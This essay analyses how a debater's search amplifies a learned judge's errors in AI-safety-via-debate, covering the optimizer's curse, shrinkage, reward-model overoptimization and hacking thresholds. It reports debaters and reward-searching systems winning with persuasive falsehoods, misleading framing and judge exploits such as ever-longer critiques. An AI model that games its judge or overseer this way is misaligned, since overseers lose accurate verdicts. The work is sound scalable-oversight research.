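# How a Debater's Search Amplifies the Errors of a Learned Judge

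## Debate, the judge and what a searching debater maximizes

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who could not settle it alone but may be able to tell which side has the better case. The judge can be a person, but in many experiments it is another AI model, usually weaker than the debaters, that makes mistakes.

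A debater with spare computing time can write sixteen arguments, or work through the replies its opponent might make, and then play the argument that looks most likely to win the verdict. Generating and comparing options like this, without changing the model's weights, is called search. The number of samples or moves of lookahead a debater can use is its search budget. A bigger budget may help the debater find a clearer proof, but it may also turn up a rare bad argument that this particular judge cannot recognize as bad.

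### The rules and the central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer (the two answers may agree). They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The judge might be told to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

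"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A listener could change sides after each statement, so the judge decides only at the end. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of covering every consideration for and against the two places. Each debater has a reason to steer that path towards the weakest point in the other's case.

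The argument for debate rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a liar who meets a competent opponent loses, and rewarding debaters for winning pushes them towards honesty. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question to be settled for each setting, and the evidence since then is mixed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models argue about short stories that the judge could not read, and found debaters more persuasive when they were defending the correct answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about science and technology. Debate raised the accuracy of their human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small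 open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, close to chance, so refuting a lie is evidently not easier than lying with a judge like that one.

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about debates judged by a fast algorithm H, which outputs 1 when Alice should win. In a debate of two statements on a question q, Alice wins if she has some statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y from Bob. Longer debates repeat this pattern. With polynomially many turns, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class is thought to reach far beyond anything H could answer unaided. But the theorem lets the designer choose an H that suits the problem and never errs on the last small step. A trained judge J may err there, so perfect play in front of J settles whether Alice has an x such that J(q,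 x, y) = 1 for every y, which is a different question.

### Why the judge is often a model, and what it returns

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest having people judge some debates and a model trained to predict their verdicts judge most of the rest. The model can be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical reason that a lab training its next model already has the previous one available as a judge. In the paper's experiments, a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a stronger model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class.

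The judge's output differs from study to study. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for a yes or no on whether the proposer, the side that offers a solution, had the right final answer. They asked eight times and averaged, so six yes votes gave the proposer a reward of 0.75 and the critic, who attacks the solution, 0.25. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a probability instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts and took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the debaters' names, because the percentages it wrote out had been overconfident. Irving and colleagues, in a small experiment with handwritten digits, compared logits, the raw numbers a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities. With two options, the difference between the logits is ln(p / (1 − p)), where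 p is the probability of the first.

The scale of the judge's score makes no difference to a debater that picks the highest-scoring finished debate. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that any strictly increasing transformation leaves that choice unchanged. The scale matters when search averages over several possible endings. Suppose one argument brings the judge to 0.70 whatever the opponent says, and another brings it to 0.99 or 0.35 with equal chance. The safe argument has the higher average probability, 0.70 against 0.67, but the gamble has the higher average logit, 1.99 against 0.85. Under a yes-or-no verdict with a threshold of 0.5, the safe argument always wins and the gamble wins half the time. Arnesen and colleagues compared different scales as training rewards. Debaters trained on the logit or the logarithm of the judge's confidence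 won 42% and 41% of their debates, respectively, against one trained on the confidence itself.

### Four ways to choose a statement

Best-of-N is the simplest search method. The debater generates N complete arguments, scores each one and uses the one with the highest score. Khan and colleagues used it with N as high as 16. It doesn't require the debater to consider what the opponent will say next.

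Beam search builds an argument piece by piece, perhaps a sentence at a time. It keeps the K most promising beginnings, extends each in several ways, scores these unfinished arguments, and again keeps the best K.

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of statements and replies, one branch per pass. On each pass it walks down from the current position, choosing at every step the move with the largest value of

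Q + c · √(ln n / m),

where Q is the move's average result so far, n counts visits to the position, m counts visits to the move and c is a constant. The square root is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, so they get their turn. At the bottom the search adds a new position, scores it or plays the debate out from there, and carries the result back up the branch. In a two-sided game, Q at the opponent's turns measures success for the opponent. When the budget runs out, the debater commonly plays the move with the most visits.

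Minimax search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply. It scores every exchange at the limit of its lookahead and works backwards, taking the reply that hurts most at each of the opponent's turns and the statement that helps most at each of its own. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built a system for competitive debating around a version of this. The system rates an argument x, with k steps of lookahead, as

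fₖ(x) = f₀(x) − γ · max fₖ₋₁(y),

where f₀ is a learned rating of the argument taken alone, the maximum runs over the counterarguments y, and γ discounts replies that the opponent may never get round to making. With γ at 0.8, an impressive argument rated 0.9 whose best rebuttal rates 0.8 comes out at 0.26. A plainer one rated 0.6, with no rebuttal better than 0.1, comes out at 0.52 and gets played.

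### Truth, score and forecast

Each of these methods maximizes a number, and it is easy to lose track of which one. Search cannot change whether an argument is true and relevant. The judge scores the finished transcript, but most search has to compare unfinished debates, so the debater needs a forecast of that score.

A model that supplies such a forecast is a value model. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2025)* describes how to train one for ordinary reasoning problems by finishing many partial texts, recording the reward each one earns, and training a classifier to predict that reward from the partial text. The ideal classifier outputs the expected reward of continuing from that text. In a debate, the reward is the judge's verdict. Arnesen and colleagues estimate the same expectation without a classifier by playing out the remaining speeches.

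A debater's statements need to be relevant as well as true. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate (2026)* points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it, so a debater can mislead without making a false statement.

Take an unfinished debate z. Let F(z) be the value model's forecast, V(z) the average score the actual judge would give over the ways the debate might continue, and V\*(z) the average that a judge who never erred would give over the same continuations. Then

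F(z) − V\*(z) = (F(z) − V(z)) + (V(z) − V\*(z)).

The difference between F and V is forecast error, and the difference between V and V\* is verdict error, evaluated partway through the debate.

Verdict errors and forecast errors behave very differently under search. A verdict error changes what counts as winning. A debater with unlimited search and full access to the judge makes no forecast errors, so it will be extremely good at winning by the judge's mistaken standard. A forecast error misleads the debater about how to win without changing what counts as winning, so it may cause the debater to lose.

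Irving and colleagues describe the Go program AlphaZero as a debater whose judge is the rules of Go. The program can misjudge a position mid-game, but the rules score the finished game exactly. Wang and colleagues note that debate, by contrast, has no winning condition written into rules. A person or a model decides who wins, and either can be wrong in the same way every time. The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate, and a judge trained on human verdicts can learn the same errors.

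Forecast error is also easier to measure than verdict error, because we can compare the forecast with the verdict that follows without knowing who was right. Measuring verdict error requires the correct answer, which debate is supposed to supply, so Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers. A better value model leaves the judge's errors in place and predicts them more accurately, so a debater that relies on it gets better at obtaining wrong verdicts.

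### Which planet is closest?

Suppose Alice and Bob debate which planet is closest to Earth on average. Alice defends Mercury, and Bob defends Venus, the answer most people give. In *Venus is not Earth's closest neighbor*, Stockman, Monroe and Cordner (2019) calculated that Mercury is closest, at an average of 1.04 astronomical units compared with 1.14 for Venus (one unit is the distance from Earth to the Sun).

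Bob opens by saying that Venus comes within 0.28 units of Earth, nearer than any other planet, which is true but irrelevant. Alice replies that Venus is just as often on the far side of the Sun, 1.72 units away, whereas Mercury orbits so close to the Sun that it is never much more than 1.4 units from Earth.

Suppose the judge has learned to trust a striking figure, and after Alice's reply it still gives Bob a 0.8 chance of being right (a number invented for this example). That is a verdict error. If Alice has no better reply, Venus is the winning answer in this game, and the more Bob searches, the more reliably he will find the argument that wins with it. Debaters in the original game choose their own answers, so with enough search Alice would say Venus too.

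Suppose instead that the judge follows Alice's reply and drops Bob to 0.1, but Bob's value model had forecast 0.8 from his opening alone. Bob could have opened by appealing to the NASA literature that calls Venus our closest planetary neighbour. The model forecast 0.5 for that opening, and it would have ended at 0.3. The forecast error therefore lowered his chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.1. This helps the truth only because Bob was on the wrong side. If Alice relied on a value model that underrated arithmetic, she might make a vague remark about Mercury's small orbit and lose a debate she could have won. Bob would have avoided his opening if he had searched one reply further ahead, but the extra search would not have helped Alice with the judge who could not go above 0.28.

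Alice can search as well, and she might find a reply that convinces even that judge, such as a suggestion to check the distances every day for a few years and take the average. So more search does not inherently favour either side, and the experiments support this. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters used search to become more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues, who trained their debaters, found in early runs that a critic with no word limit wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* reports gains only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The central question is when more search produces persuasive falsehoods rather than better true arguments.

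## Why the highest-scored argument is overrated

Suppose a debater uses best-of-N with sixteen arguments, and the judge's errors average out to zero over many arguments. The winning argument's score will still be too high on average, because an argument can score highest by being good or by being overrated by this judge, and usually both contribute.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Its simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks it expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. *Lecture Notes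 on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for other numbers of options. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

The general proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the option that is truly best B (they may be the same one). Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

V(A) − μ(A) ≥ V(A) − μ(B) ≥ V(B) − μ(B).

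The first step holds because B is worth at least as much as A, and the second because A has the higher estimate. Which option is B doesn't depend on the estimates, so B's error, on the right, averages zero. The overestimate of A, on the left, is never smaller than B's error, so its average can't be negative. That average is positive whenever an option other than B can get the highest estimate.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options have identical true values. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. With −2, 0 and 2, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (These disappointments come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; the original paper had 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.) Sixteen samples from one model on one question may well be close in quality, which would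 put best-of-N nearer the worst case.

Errors that all the options share do less damage. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and people pick that option. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the estimate of the chosen option is right on average. Similarly, a judge biased towards Venus raises the score of every argument for Venus by the same amount. This may decide the verdict, but it doesn't affect which of his arguments Bob chooses, because that depends on how the judge's errors differ between arguments.

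### Quality plus error

To quantify this for arguments, let an argument's true quality be the score that a judge who never erred would give it. The actual score is true quality plus an error. Suppose that true quality is normally distributed across the debater's candidates, with mean m and variance q. Suppose also that the errors are normally distributed, with mean zero and variance e, and are independent of quality and of each other.

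This independence still allows a frozen judge to overrate the same argument every time, because the randomness in the model comes mostly from which arguments the debater writes. Averaging eight votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, removes some of the vote-to-vote noise but not the rest of the error.

The scores then have variance q + e. Let M_N be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is about 0.85 for N = 3, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.51 for N = 100. The winner's expected score is m + √(q + e) · M_N. For normal variables, the share of any score's distance from the mean that we should put down to quality is q/(q + e), and the remainder is error. So the winner's true quality exceeds the average by

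q/√(q + e) · M_N,

and its score exceeds its true quality by

e/√(q + e) · M_N.

Suppose scores average 50 points, quality has a standard deviation of 6 points, and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 8 points. Then q = 36, e = 64 and √(q + e) = 10.

| Arguments written | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 5.4 |
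| 16 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 59.0 | 16.1 |

With 100 arguments, the overrating is about three times what it was with three, but it makes up 64% of the winner's lead over the average in every row, because e/(q + e) doesn't depend on N. Returns also diminish quickly: going from one argument to three adds 3.1 points of true quality, while going from 16 to 100 adds only 2.6. A better judge can help more than a bigger search. If the standard deviation of the judge's error were 4 instead of 8, the highest-scored of 16 arguments would have a true quality of 58.8, almost as good as the highest-scored of 100 under the original judge.

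Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the rewrite that tests best. They also tested it with Qwen language models, which wrote four rewrites at a time. Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions, picked winners using a small part of that set, and measured how the winners did on the rest. When 16 questions decided the winner, its lead over the average rewrite on the other questions was only 1% to 51% of its lead on those 16. Across nine settings and a range of test sizes, the normal model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064. It was too optimistic where a few catastrophically bad rewrites gave the true effects heavy tails.

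This is good evidence for the arithmetic, but the errors came from testing on too few questions, and a longer test would shrink them. Asking the same judge again would not shrink its fixed bias toward some argument. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, shows that if one set of estimates picks the winner and a second, independent set values it, the second value is right on average. For a debate, that would require a second judge whose errors are independent of the first's. Even then, a single estimate may be far off. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in a system's reported gain but left individual estimates wrong by about 6 points.

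### More search still finds a better argument

Despite the curse, searching harder still improves the chosen argument in the table, where true quality rises all the way down. The best of 100 is more overrated than the best of 16, but it is also a better argument. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, explains that the curse makes the estimate of the chosen option's value too optimistic but does not necessarily make the choice a bad one. If every score is quality plus the same kind of noise, a higher score is still better evidence of quality than a lower one, and the debater has no better information to choose by.

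This doesn't depend on quality being normally distributed. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assume that true quality has a floor and a ceiling. They prove that with independent normal errors of constant variance, the expected quality of the highest-scored of N options never falls as N grows, and that it approaches the ceiling. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result for quality with no ceiling. If the errors are independent of quality and very large errors are rare enough, as with normal errors, the expected quality of options scoring above a cutoff grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

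The effect of repeated selection also depends on how luck is distributed. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was skill plus a fixed amount of luck, and replaced the worst-performing tenth in every period. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck was normally distributed, but eventually fell back when luck had a long tail.

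So the curse alone can't explain a debater whose arguments get worse as it searches more. The judge's errors must also differ in some other way. They might have heavy tails, so that very large overratings are far more common than under a normal distribution. They might vary more for bad arguments than for good ones. Or the judge might tend to overrate worse arguments more, as it would if it rewarded confident statements and the weakest arguments were the most confident.

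### Shrinking the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with what we believed beforehand. In the normal model, Bayes' rule gives the expected true quality of an argument with score S as

m + w · (S − m), where w = q/(q + e).

This is called shrinkage because it pulls the score towards the prior mean m. In the example, w is 0.36, so an average winning score of 67.7 from sixteen arguments shrinks to 56.4, the true quality in the table.

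Even an unbiased score needs correcting. The judge in the example is unbiased in the sense that arguments with a true quality of 50 score 50 on average, but someone reading a verdict has to estimate the quality from the score. Arguments that score 68 have an average true quality of only 56.5, because most arguments have a true quality near 50 and overrated arguments are more common than excellent ones.

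The formula doesn't include the number of arguments, so an overseer who sees only the winner can shrink its score without knowing how many others the debater discarded, provided that m and q describe the whole pool the debater drew from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) illustrates this with simulated experiments. Among the experiments that passed a significance test, the raw estimates were too high, but the shrunken ones were right on average, whatever the threshold.

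That simulation used the correct prior. In an earlier version of the paper, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. If the overseer believes quality has a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 6, w becomes 0.5, the score of 67.7 shrinks only to 58.9, and the argument is still overrated by 2.5 points. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that mistakes in this direction will be typical, because people who know little tend to choose a prior that is too wide.

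One way to get a prior is to estimate it from the candidates. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system for improving prompts, fits one prior to all the candidate changes and shrinks each measured gain towards the common mean. Hu and Tang estimated the noise from the answers to individual test questions. With 16 questions, the winners' raw leads were 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinkage brought them to within 0.6 points of the truth.

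Debate makes this harder. We can measure q + e from the spread of the judge's scores (it is 100 in the example), but not how much of it is error. To separate q from e, we need some arguments whose quality we already know, just as we need questions with known answers to measure verdict error.

A debater whose reward is the judge's verdict has little incentive to help correct the overrating, because it receives the whole score, including the excess. It does have an incentive to shrink its own forecasts of the verdict, because if they are too high, it will receive less than it predicted.

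### When shrinkage changes the choice

If the judge is equally reliable on every argument, w is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then moves every score the same fraction of the way towards m, so the ranking doesn't change, and a debater that wanted the truly best argument would pick the same one with or without the correction. The correction can still affect whether to use the winner at all, but in Hu and Tang's experiments, a Bayesian rule for deciding when to accept the best rewrite did no better over whole runs than accepting anything that scored higher. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports a similar result for language model leaderboards, where correcting the winning score reduced its inflation but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

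The ranking can change when the judge is more reliable on some arguments than on others. Suppose Alice has two arguments for Mercury. One is a simple calculation that the judge can check, so the judge's error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The other relies on an unfamiliar technical result, so the standard deviation is 12 points. The prior is the same as before, with a mean of 50 and q = 36. The judge gives the calculation 60 and the technical argument 68.

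For the calculation, w = 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8, and its expected quality is 58. For the technical argument, w = 36/(36 + 144) = 0.2, and its expected quality is 53.6. The calculation is the better choice, and the technical argument would have to score above 90 to beat it. But a debater that searches for the highest judge score will still choose the technical argument.

Alice may not know which of her arguments the judge finds hard to assess. A very high score can then be a sign that the score is unreliable. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) is based on this idea. Suppose half of her candidate arguments are checkable and half are technical, but they aren't labeled. Arguments that score 70 have an average true quality of 54.8, and about 93% of them are technical. Arguments that score 64 are slightly better on average,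 at 55.2, because more of them are checkable.

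## When more samples select falsehoods

Suppose a single advocate, with no opponent, argues before a judge whose scoring is fixed. The advocate uses best-of-N, writing arguments x₁ to x_N independently of one another and playing

x̂ = argmax s(xᵢ),

where s is the judge score. If the judge's errors were equally large on every argument and unrelated to quality, a larger N would still give better arguments, in spite of the optimizer's curse. Learned judges often break that pattern. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A reward model (a model trained to score answers, which does the judge's job here) then picked one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% but was down to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.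 Nobody argues against the chosen answer in these tasks, so they are a reasonable stand-in for a lone advocate.

### Measuring the strength of selection

Researchers usually measure how strongly best-of-N selects by its KL divergence. To compute it, they divide the probability that the advocate makes an argument with search by the probability that it does so without search, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the arguments that search selects.

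To calculate it, let u be the percentile of an argument's score among everything the advocate might write, on a scale from 0 to 1. One random argument is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of N lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). That density is also the ratio we want, because the density without search is 1 everywhere. The average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

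KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0 for a single argument, 1.8 for N = 16, 5.0 for N = 400 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. It assumes that no two arguments get the same score. It doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so KL measures how far search moves the advocate from its usual arguments but not whether the move improves them.

### The true score rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes with the number of answers sampled. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality (the "gold" score). They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to reproduce its preference labels, and used these proxies to pick the best of N answers from a GPT-3 model. As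 N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

With d for the square root of KL, the gold score's gain over a single answer followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. So if the best N were 19, where KL is 2, the whole gain would be gone by about N = 8,100, where KL is 8.

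Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also raised the gold score. Using a larger model to write the answers made surprisingly little difference to how much the proxy was exploited. With 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is somewhat reassuring about strong debaters facing weak judges, but Gao and colleagues warn that their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare different kinds of optimization.

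Independent, normally distributed noise can't produce the fall, so they mainly suspect that selection favors answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might correctly learn that longer answers are better among ordinary ones, then keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

If so, training data should limit how much search is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive such a limit for a simplified model in which the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. The achievable gain grows roughly as

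√min(log M, KL).

In a test with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once KL exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, there is no reliable signal for selecting among extra samples. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%.

### The upper tails decide

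These curves describe average quality. To see when the winner is likely to be false, suppose a fraction w of the advocate's arguments are false and the rest are sound. Let f(s) and g(s) be the densities of judge scores among the false and sound arguments, respectively, meaning how common scores near s are in each group.

If the winner scored s, the other N − 1 arguments all scored lower. The probability of that is the same whether the winner is false or sound, so it cancels, and

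odds that the winner is false = w/(1 − w) · f(s)/g(s).

The number of arguments, N, doesn't appear in this formula. A larger N matters because it raises the winning score, and the ratio f/g may be very different at higher scores. For large N, the outcome depends on which kind of argument is more common among extremely high scores.

Suppose 95% of the arguments are sound, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% are false, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The judge has no bias towards falsehood on average, but its scores for false arguments are more erratic. Then

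f(s)/g(s) = (1/1.5) · exp(s²/2 − s²/4.5) ≈ 0.67 · exp(0.28 s²).

A winner that scores 2 has a 9.6% chance of being false. The chance rises to 30% at a score of 3 and 75% at a score of 4. Above 3.47, the winner is more likely to be false than true.

Averaging over the winner's possible scores gives the first column of results below. In the second column, the spreads are swapped, so the sound arguments have the standard deviation of 1.5. In the third, the false arguments again have the wider spread, but the sound ones score 1 point higher on average.

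| Arguments written | False share of winners, false arguments more spread out | Sound arguments more spread out | False more spread out, sound average 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 10.6% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 400 | 40.6% | 0.06% | 10% |

With 400 arguments, the first advocate presents a falsehood eight times as often as it would without search, although only one in twenty of its arguments is false. With the spreads swapped, the same search almost eliminates falsehoods. The third advocate's false share drops to 2.8% with four arguments, then climbs past the original 5% as the number of arguments grows, because a higher average for sound arguments delays the rise but doesn't prevent it.

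Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, prove the general version. When both kinds of score are normally distributed, the kind with the larger standard deviation eventually wins almost every time, whatever the means. The means decide only if the standard deviations are equal. If correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c), the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

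N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

For the third advocate this gives e², or about 7. If the sound arguments' lead were 2 points instead of 1, it would be e⁸, or about 3,000. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out how common each kind of answer is. When only one argument in twenty is false, N must be far larger than the formula gives before false arguments win half the time, although the third advocate's false share starts rising at roughly the N it gives.

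Going from one argument to two improves accuracy exactly when a sound argument outscores a false one more than half the time. In the first two columns of the table, each kind outscores the other half the time, so a second argument leaves the false share at 5%. Researchers often test judges on pairs of one sound and one false argument. From the results we can predict whether a second sample will help, but we learn very little about the effect of the four-hundredth.

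Yano and colleagues used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. So a reward model can distinguish typical correct answers from typical wrong ones and still give its highest scores to wrong ones.

Even when the tails favor the truth, the false share falls slowly with more samples if the judge is imperfect. If the judge never erred, the advocate would fail only when none of its N arguments was sound, and the probability of that falls exponentially with N. With an imperfect judge and the more favorable spreads in the table, the false share falls roughly as N^−1.25, apart from logarithmic factors.

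### Judges that only accept or reject

If a judge can only accept or reject arguments, its scores have no upper tail. Suppose an advocate's case is so hard to make that only 5% of its arguments are sound. The judge accepts 90% of sound arguments and 2% of false ones, and the advocate uses any argument the judge accepts. Of every 1,000 arguments, the judge accepts 45 sound ones and 19 false ones, so an accepted argument is sound 70% of the time. The advocate's chance of ending up with an accepted, sound argument is 4.5% if it writes one argument, 46% if it writes 16, and 70% if it writes 400.

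More search never hurts here, but it can't get past 70%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general formula and concludes that search with a small budget works almost as well as it would with a perfect judge, while search with a large budget is limited by the ceiling. With finer scores, more search can hurt. If the judge reports a probability to many decimal places, the advocate can keep looking for an even more overrated argument after finding an acceptable one.

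The number of attempts is informative too. When the judge has rejected dozens of arguments on a question before accepting one, sound arguments are probably rare on that question, and the accepted one deserves more suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted solution is wrong as

(1 − α) · ε/ρ,

where α is the share of solutions that are right, ε is the judge's chance of accepting a wrong one, and ρ is the share it accepts overall. Take a judge that accepts every right solution and 1% of wrong ones. If it accepts one solution in four, about 3% of the accepted ones are wrong. If it accepts one in fifty, about half are. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they did find more false ones on problems that had needed more attempts, and language models doing the same check underestimated the problem. An audience that sees only the winning argument doesn't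 know how many attempts it took.

### The hacking threshold

True quality usually comes in degrees, and score distributions are rarely normal. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem that covers these cases. Let r(u) be the average true quality of the arguments whose judge score is at percentile u. The expected quality of the best of N is then

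T(N) = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The theorem assumes that true quality is bounded and that no two arguments share a score. It also requires a larger N to shift weight steadily towards higher percentiles, which best-of-N does. The conclusion is that T(N) has at most one turning point, so there are four possible curves:

- steady gain, if true quality rises with the score at both the bottom and the top of the range;
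- gain then loss, if it rises at the bottom and falls at the top;
- loss then gain, if it falls at the bottom and rises at the top;
- steady loss, if it falls at both ends.

A real search starts at N = 1, so it may show only part of a curve. If quality starts falling at a low enough percentile, the peak would come before N = 1, and the advocate would only lose quality by drawing more samples.

In the gain-then-loss case, Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. Beyond it the judge score and the KL keep rising while true quality falls. The threshold is the N that solves

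∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N) and positive above it. At N = 16 that percentile is 0.94, so a debater that searches slightly more plays arguments from the top 6% more often and the rest less often. The threshold is the point where this shift stops helping.

For example, let r(u) = u − 0.75u². True quality rises with the judge score up to the 67th percentile and then declines. Working out the integral gives

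T(N) = N/(N + 1) − 0.75 · N/(N + 2),

which is 0.25 for one argument, 0.30 for three or four, and 0.25 again in the limit of unlimited search. The threshold is 3.45, and an advocate that searches without limit gives back everything it gained.

However, the theorem also requires r itself to have at most one turning point. The proof relies on a classical result about how often an integral can change sign as N varies, but that result applies to a fixed function, and the function in the proof changes with N. Suppose, for example, that arguments between the 50th and 90th percentiles are sound, as are those in the top 0.1%, and all the others are false. The winner is sound 40% of the time with one argument, 60% with four, 5% with fifty and 63% with a thousand, so the curve turns twice. A judge with two unrelated weaknesses could plausibly produce a similar curve, so a gain or decline over one range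 of N may not continue at larger N.

This rise and fall in true quality is easy to produce. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a prompt and made the proxy score agree with the true score except near the top, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5% of answers, large searches lowered true quality. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, and some of these were so poor that it was best not to search at all. Locating a threshold requires true scores for a sample of arguments, so it is limited by the same shortage of known answers as measuring verdict error.

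### Worst-case losses in expected quality

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how bad best-of-N can be when all we know is the judge's average error. They measure regret, which is how far the expected quality of the selected argument falls short of that of some good reference policy. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and we leave out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

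regret ≲ C/N + √N · ε.

Here ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on the arguments the advocate ordinarily writes. The coverage C measures how rarely the advocate writes arguments as good as the reference policy's. If the reference policy writes only sound arguments, and 5% of the advocate's arguments are sound, C is 20.

The first term shrinks with N because a larger sample is more likely to include a good argument. The second term grows because best-of-N can select a given argument up to N times as often as the advocate would without search. The average squared error on the selected arguments can therefore be up to N times as large as it is without search, and the root-mean-square error up to √N times as large.

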